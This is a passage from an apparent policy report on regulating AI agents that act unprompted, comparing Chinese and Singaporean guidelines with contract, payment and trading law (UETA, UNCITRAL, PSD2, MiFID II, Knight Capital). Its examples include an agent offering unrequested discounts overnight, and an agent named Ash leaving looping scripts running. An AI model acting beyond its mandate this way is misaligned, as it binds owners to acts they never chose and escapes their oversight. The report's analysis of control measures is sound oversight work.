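Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* describes the January version as voluntary. The owner would break no law merely by ignoring it, and much of its advice only asks organisations to "consider" a measure. She could consider an approval gate, decide against it and still claim to have followed that advice. The advice can become legally binding if a customer or supplier writes it into a contract. Mondaq adds that AI companies have used earlier voluntary guidance from the same agency.

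In October, the Monetary Authority of Singapore released guidelines on managing AI risk, and the agency behind the framework began three initiatives on testing agents, according to The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?*. The article argues that the guardrails on what agents do should also cover how human they seem.

### China

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents. According to ECNS's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The invoice agent fits the Chinese definition better than Singapore's description, because the Chinese definition doesn't require a user to define the goal. Autonomous perception could include noticing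 an overdue bill without being asked, although a prompted agent also perceives things once it is running.

The guidelines promote agents as much as they regulate them. They identify 19 uses to encourage and support a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*, a Taiwanese news report. According to the same report, they also call for product rules, stronger control of agents' behaviour, and a system that regulates agents by category and level. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis, treats the document as a statement of policy and divides the risks into those inherent in agents, those from suppliers, and those that arise in use.

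None of these accounts describes a rule on timers, events or self-set goals. It is too early to judge the guidelines because the detailed tiers are still to come. In October, Beijing's city government was still promising to explore such tiers, according to 科技日报's *十条举措让智能体更“能干* (2026). Once the tiers exist, the guidelines should be judged on whether adding a heartbeat can move an agent into a stricter tier.

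Technical standards have advanced faster. In June, China published seven national standards for connecting agents, covering identity codes, descriptions of what agents can do, and how agents find each other and call tools. 祝 (2026) reports in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* that the standards are meant to make agents traceable as well as compatible. An identity code could help the sole trader find out whose agent wrote to him, but not why it wrote that night. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, reports an official at the standards institute as saying that standards on auditing agents and on their transactions were still to come. The audit standard would be the natural place to cover a log of agents' starts.

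China also wants other countries to make their agents compatible. Its proposal of 17 July, 国家互联网信息办公室's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), has ten points on matters such as shared standards, data flows and help for developing countries. A search for the Chinese equivalents of the five words found no mention of how an agent starts. The proposal does urge a move from "controllable interaction" between agents towards "autonomous collaboration". When a message from one agent starts another, as happened with Ash and Flux, no human has requested the second run. Connecting more agents would make such starts more common.

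A warehouse in Nanjing shows why a government might not want to discourage unprompted work. The telecoms company ZTE has an agent there that rearranges stock at night when there is nothing to pick, moving the parts needed for the next day's orders closer. According to a ZTE vice-president cited in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), this cut the monthly picking distance from more than 400 kilometres to 160. The agent appears to work towards a purpose the company set, and a misplaced box is easy to move back, so it needs far fewer controls than an agent that writes to customers.

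### Speed and the international picture

Governments may be able to agree on safeguards without adopting the same laws. In September, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, named evaluation and incident reporting as areas of common ground (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

In autumn 2026 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, which discusses how agents strain existing models of governance. A Chinese digest of the article, 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), reports that its writers want governance to focus on three questions: what the system did, why it was allowed to do it, and who is responsible. As with NIST's proposals on identity, answering the second question would identify the owner's general instruction but not necessarily the timer.

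According to 虎嗅网, Signé and Yee Amezaga also favour checking an agent's behaviour at several points while it runs, and they stress the interests of people who are affected by an agent without using it. The job applicants are such people. The digest's own example is a city that uses an agent to approve welfare payments. Claimants may not know that software assessed them and may have no way to object.

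虎嗅网 describes a conflict between control and speed. An agent can finish several actions in seconds, while a human review takes minutes or hours, so frequent approvals remove much of the agent's benefit. This objection is serious for prompted work, where somebody is waiting for the result, but much weaker for the invoice agent, because nobody is waiting at 03:00 and a bill that is already 40 days late can wait until 09:00. Delay would be worse for Stability's agents, since a network fault at night may need fixing at once. A rule that made unprompted runs wait for approval, except in emergencies named in advance, would therefore do the small firm very little harm.

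## Older rules for machines that start transactions: contracts, payments and trading

Making an unprompted agent wait for approval would inconvenience the small firm very little, but some businesses have always wanted machines that act without waiting. Lawmakers made rules for such machines in contracts, payments and financial trading long before language models had access to email. Contract law determines who is responsible for what a machine agrees to, and the payment and trading rules also limit which transactions it may start.

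### Contracts that no person reviewed

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA; National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) is a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review or action by an individual. This definition distinguishes initiating from responding, unlike the definitions of AI in the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework. But UETA uses it to make automated deals valid and sets no limits on them.

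In an example from the drafters' official comments, a carmaker's computer receives information within preset parameters and sends an order to a supplier. If the supplier's computer confirms the order, the companies have a contract, even if no employee at either company knew about it. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* contains the same rule in state law. The carmaker's order is a watched event, because people chose both the task and the condition that triggers it.

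An electronic agent's acts bind whoever uses it. According to the comments, the agent is a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and the intention that contract law requires comes from how people program and use it. Once a party activates the agent, it can act without that party's further attention. This reasoning is close to the sceptic's view that a configured agent is still a prompted one, and it works well for deciding who is responsible for a deal. The owner of the small firm could not escape a contract by showing that she was asleep when her agent made it.

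The drafters assumed that an agent could act only within its preset programming. But they foresaw that software might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and even devise new instructions for itself, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether the user of such software would still have to honour everything it agreed to.

The Act treats errors differently depending on who made them. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the mistake if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the mistake, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. This gives the agent's owner a reason to add a confirmation screen for customers. The comments call an error by the agent itself a system error, and the general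 law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. An owner whose agent offers an unwanted discount therefore gets no special protection.

### What UNCITRAL adds on unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. It has no effect in a country until the legislature enacts it. It defines an automated system as one capable of "carrying out actions" without requiring human review or intervention. A 2005 UN convention refers to systems that initiate an action, as the US Act does. The model law drops the word "initiate", although its definition is meant to be consistent with the convention's.

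The guide distinguishes AI systems, which can carry out actions to achieve a predefined objective, from older software, which carries out only predefined actions. But UNCITRAL avoids calling AI systems "autonomous" because the word might suggest that they have a will of their own. The model law doesn't require human oversight and leaves that to other laws.

Under Article 7, an action belongs to whoever uses the system "for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed another procedure for deciding whose action it is. The guide calls for an objective assessment that considers who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know about each operation. The owner could object that she never used her agent for the purpose of offering discounts, but the fact that she didn't expect the result isn't enough to make the action someone else's.

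Article 8 then limits what the other party can do with an unexpected action. Countries may leave this article out, and contracting parties may agree on a different rule. Where it applies, the customer cannot rely on the action if two conditions are both met:

- The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The customer knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

The table applies these conditions to three versions of the 03:00 email.

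| What the agent offers | Could the firm reasonably have expected it? | Should the customer have known it was unexpected? | Can he rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% off for payment this week | Probably | No | Yes |
| 95% off for payment this week | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 5% off, after the owner had agreed a later date by telephone | Probably, since the agent knew nothing of the call | Possibly | Probably |

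The 5% discount is a common way to get a late customer to pay, so Article 8 is unlikely to help the owner. According to the guide, the drafters intended the article for outcomes that would have made a party refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The article could also become less useful as people learn more about agents. Information available to the owner about how the system works counts towards what she could have expected, although, according to the guide, she may not readily understand it. A provider's warning that its agent sometimes improvises would therefore weaken her case.

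Businesses can settle these questions in advance by agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this at the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). Small firms and sole traders will rarely have such an agreement.

### Is the firm bound by the discount?

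Under both texts, the email counts as the firm's own. Whether the firm must accept 95% of the bill then depends on ordinary contract law, which also provides the owner's best argument. In English law, a creditor's promise to accept part of a debt as full payment is generally not binding unless the debtor gives something in return, a rule the House of Lords applied in *Foakes v Beer* (1884). The sole trader already owes the whole sum and is 40 days late, so paying most of it gives the firm nothing new. The trader could still argue that he relied on the promise and that it would be unfair to let the firm go back on it.

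The answer depends on the country and the deal. US law on the sale of goods lets the parties change a contract in good faith even if one side gets nothing in return, so an American customer who had bought goods would have a stronger case. If the agent instead offers 5% off the next order, the customer gives something new by ordering, and the firm has to honour the discount once he accepts. The owner can normally withdraw the offer if she finds out about it before then.

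The firm may therefore have to honour a discount that nobody there chose to offer. That gives the owner a financial reason to restrain her agent, but a weak one when the discount is 5% of one bill. Neither text helps the job applicants. The US Act applies only to dealings between two or more parties, and the agent ranked the applicants without contacting any of them.

### Who starts a payment?

The US Act excludes payment systems because clearing a cheque or transferring money involves many parties besides the two who made the contract. Payment law developed separately, and under it much depends on who starts the transaction.

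Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a customer who starts an electronic payment, such as a bank transfer, must normally prove her identity in two independent ways, for example with her phone and a fingerprint. Other payments start with the merchant, as when a gym collects a monthly direct debit or a streaming service charges a stored card. The customer gives the merchant a mandate once (what this report calls standing authority), and the merchant can then collect payments without her taking part.

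The directive gives her two rights to make up for her absence. If the mandate did not state the exact amount, and the merchant takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she can claim a refund within eight weeks. Unlike UNCITRAL's Article 8, this rule applies even if the other side didn't know anything was wrong. She can also withdraw her consent to a series of payments, which makes any later payment in the series unauthorised. Banks may exclude both rights in their contracts with business customers, so the small firm may have neither. US rules on preauthorised transfers likewise require a consumer's signed or similarly authenticated authorisation and let her stop a scheduled payment.

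An agent that buys something at 03:00 fits neither arrangement well. Suppose the firm's agent detects that printer paper is running out and orders more. The customer's side starts the purchase, but the customer is asleep and cannot prove her identity. The merchant could start the payment under a mandate, but the customer would have had to give the merchant that mandate before the agent chose where to shop. Claude Duet avoids the problem by asking its user to approve every payment.

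### A mandate for an absent buyer

In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other organisations announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a voluntary technical specification for passing proof of a customer's permission between her agent, the merchant and the payment companies. The proof consists of mandates, which are digital documents with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change to the document.

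If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and signs a mandate for it. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that describes what the agent may buy. Google's example is buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, with conditions such as a price limit and timing. Once the conditions are met, the agent can complete the purchase without asking her again. The card network and the customer's bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

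The first published format for an intent mandate contained:

- a description of the purchase in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the user confirms
- optional lists of permitted merchants and specific products
- an optional requirement that the purchase be refundable
- a setting that requires the user to confirm the basket, which is on by default and which only a signed mandate can switch off
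- a compulsory expiry date

The owner could sign a mandate for one box of printer paper from either of two named shops, valid until the end of the month. That is much narrower than "keep the paperwork in order", and the merchant and bank can see when it has expired. The format requires her to set an expiry date, although she could choose one ten years away.

The first format's weak point was that it had no field for a price limit. A limit would have gone into the description, where a model has to interpret it. Software can reliably reject a purchase from a shop that isn't on the list, but "about £30" is closer to an instruction in OpenClaw's SOUL.md. The developers said they would add fields for purchases made with nobody present.

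A mandate also controls only the purchase, so the agent could check the price of paper at every heartbeat for a month without further permission.

### Algorithms that decide when to trade

EU financial law comes closest to regulating initiative directly. Its main statute on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines features of an order, such as "whether to initiate the order", with limited or no human intervention. The duties attached to algorithmic trading therefore cover trading by machines that start transactions themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) contains most of the detail and applies to investment firms that use such algorithms.

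Before the algorithm trades, the firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading and set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. A person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must record who made it, who approved it and when.

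Once the algorithm is running, each order must pass four pre-trade controls. Price collars block orders outside set price limits, two other controls block orders with an unusually large value or volume, and the fourth caps the number of messages the firm sends to the market. The firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

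The regulation also requires a throttle, which counts how often an algorithm has applied a strategy. After a number of repeated executions chosen by the firm, the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member", however sound each order looks on its own.

The kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. As the rule is worded, this removes orders already sent to the market but does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones. Other articles require arrangements to shut down the algorithm itself.

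While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must also monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, strategies and controls and produce a validation report for senior management to approve. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm must correct any deficiencies, but its permission to run an algorithm doesn't lapse if nobody renews it.

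The rules on testing and authorisation before deployment do not apply to algorithms that only recommend trades and leave people to execute the orders by hand. This distinction resembles the one between an invoice agent that drafts an email and one that sends it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, showed on 1 August 2012 what can happen without effective controls of this kind. It had updated the software of a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the case, explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to one server and that nobody checked. Knight had earlier moved the feature that stopped the old code on that server from sending orders once a customer's order was complete, and had never retested the code.

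The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that in the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. When the orders stopped, it held a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy, according to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News. Automated emails had pointed to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

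Knight's router sent nearly 19,000 orders for each customer order, at an average of almost 1,500 a second. An alert that arrived at the EU's five-second limit would have come after about 7,400 orders, and a person would still have had to read it and find the fault. A throttle works automatically. If one had disabled the router after 100 orders per customer order, an illustrative figure, Knight would have sent at most 21,200 orders, about 0.5% of the actual total.

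Customers had requested the original 212 trades, so the router did not set its own goal. Like the looping scripts that the OpenClaw agent Ash left running, it kept going after the requests had served their purpose.

The EU regulation came later and did not apply to Knight, but the US Market Access Rule was already in force on the day. It required brokers to have suitable controls to limit the risks of their access to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) was the first enforcement action under that rule, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it. Like a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the rule could not guarantee that the controls worked.

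### The eight grades

The contracts column covers the US Act and UNCITRAL's model law. The payments column combines the EU directive with the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, and the trading column covers the EU regulation.

| Control | Contracts | Payments | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Absent | Explicit: mandate given in advance | Explicit: authorisation before deployment |
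| Limits on triggers | Absent | By extension: conditions in the mandate | By extension: authorisation of substantial updates |
| Caps | Absent | By extension: refund of unexpectedly large charges | Explicit: order limits and throttle |
| Tiers of action | Absent | Explicit: user confirms the basket unless she has waived this | Explicit: separate authorisation of blocked orders |
| Expiry | Absent | Explicit: compulsory expiry date | By extension: yearly validation |
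| Log of starts | Absent | Explicit: record of whether a person was present | Explicit: record of the algorithm behind each order |
| Notice | Absent | By extension: transaction details for the payer | Explicit for the firm's staff, absent for counterparties |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | Absent | Explicit: withdrawal of consent to later payments | Explicit: strategy stays disabled until a person re-enables it |

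The US Act includes self-initiated action in its definition but still gets eight grades of "absent", because it has no rule on whether or when an agent should start acting. The payments grades for tiers of action, expiry and the log depend on the protocol, which is voluntary. The payments log shows that no person was present and the trading log identifies the algorithm, but neither has to record the event that started the transaction.

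### What would carry over to a general-purpose agent

Software can check a share order's price, quantity and venue, or a payment's amount and recipient, against set limits. An instruction such as "Keep the paperwork in order" has no such details to check. Critics could fairly say that trading rules work only because trading algorithms do one narrow thing. This objection applies to some of the eight controls more than others, because some don't require software to understand what the agent is doing.

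The throttle would be easy to apply to agents because it only requires counting runs. Suppose the owner goes on holiday for two weeks and forgets about the invoice agent. At 48 runs a day, it would run 672 times, and at the illustrative error rate of 1% per run it would commit nearly seven unwanted acts on average. If the heartbeat switched itself off after 48 runs without any activity from the owner, the average would be about half an unwanted act. Some work would not get done while she was away, but she could restart the agent from her phone.

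Authorisation before deployment and a compulsory expiry date would also carry over. They depend on a person's approval and a date, and software can enforce both without interpreting an email. A rule for brokers that give clients direct access to a market would carry over too. Under that rule, only the broker may change the limits on a client's orders, and every order must be checked against them. An OpenClaw owner could protect the agent's timers in the same way.

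Limits on value would carry over only where the agent's action contains a number that software can find. A discount written into the body of an email is hard to check reliably. If the agent could grant discounts only by filling in a field in the firm's accounts software, that software could reject anything above zero. Trading systems are narrow partly because they were designed that way, and a developer can give a general-purpose agent similarly narrow tools for the actions that matter most.

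The kill function needs a similar change, because it cancels only unexecuted orders. If the firm's software held all night-time emails until 09:00, the owner could cancel them the way a trading firm cancels unexecuted orders.

Real-time monitoring would not work for a small firm that has nobody to watch its agent overnight. The regulation requires monitoring while a firm is sending orders, but the owner could instead let the agent run only when she is available. The duty to test that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" is also much harder to meet. A trading firm can describe in some detail what it intends its algorithm to do, whereas the owner bought a general-purpose agent partly to avoid having to describe this.

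The job applicants would gain the least. The agent can rank them all in a single run, so a throttle would act too late. A ranking also has no amount or recipient for software to check. Trading firms hardly face this problem, because an algorithm connected only to an exchange has no access to CVs.
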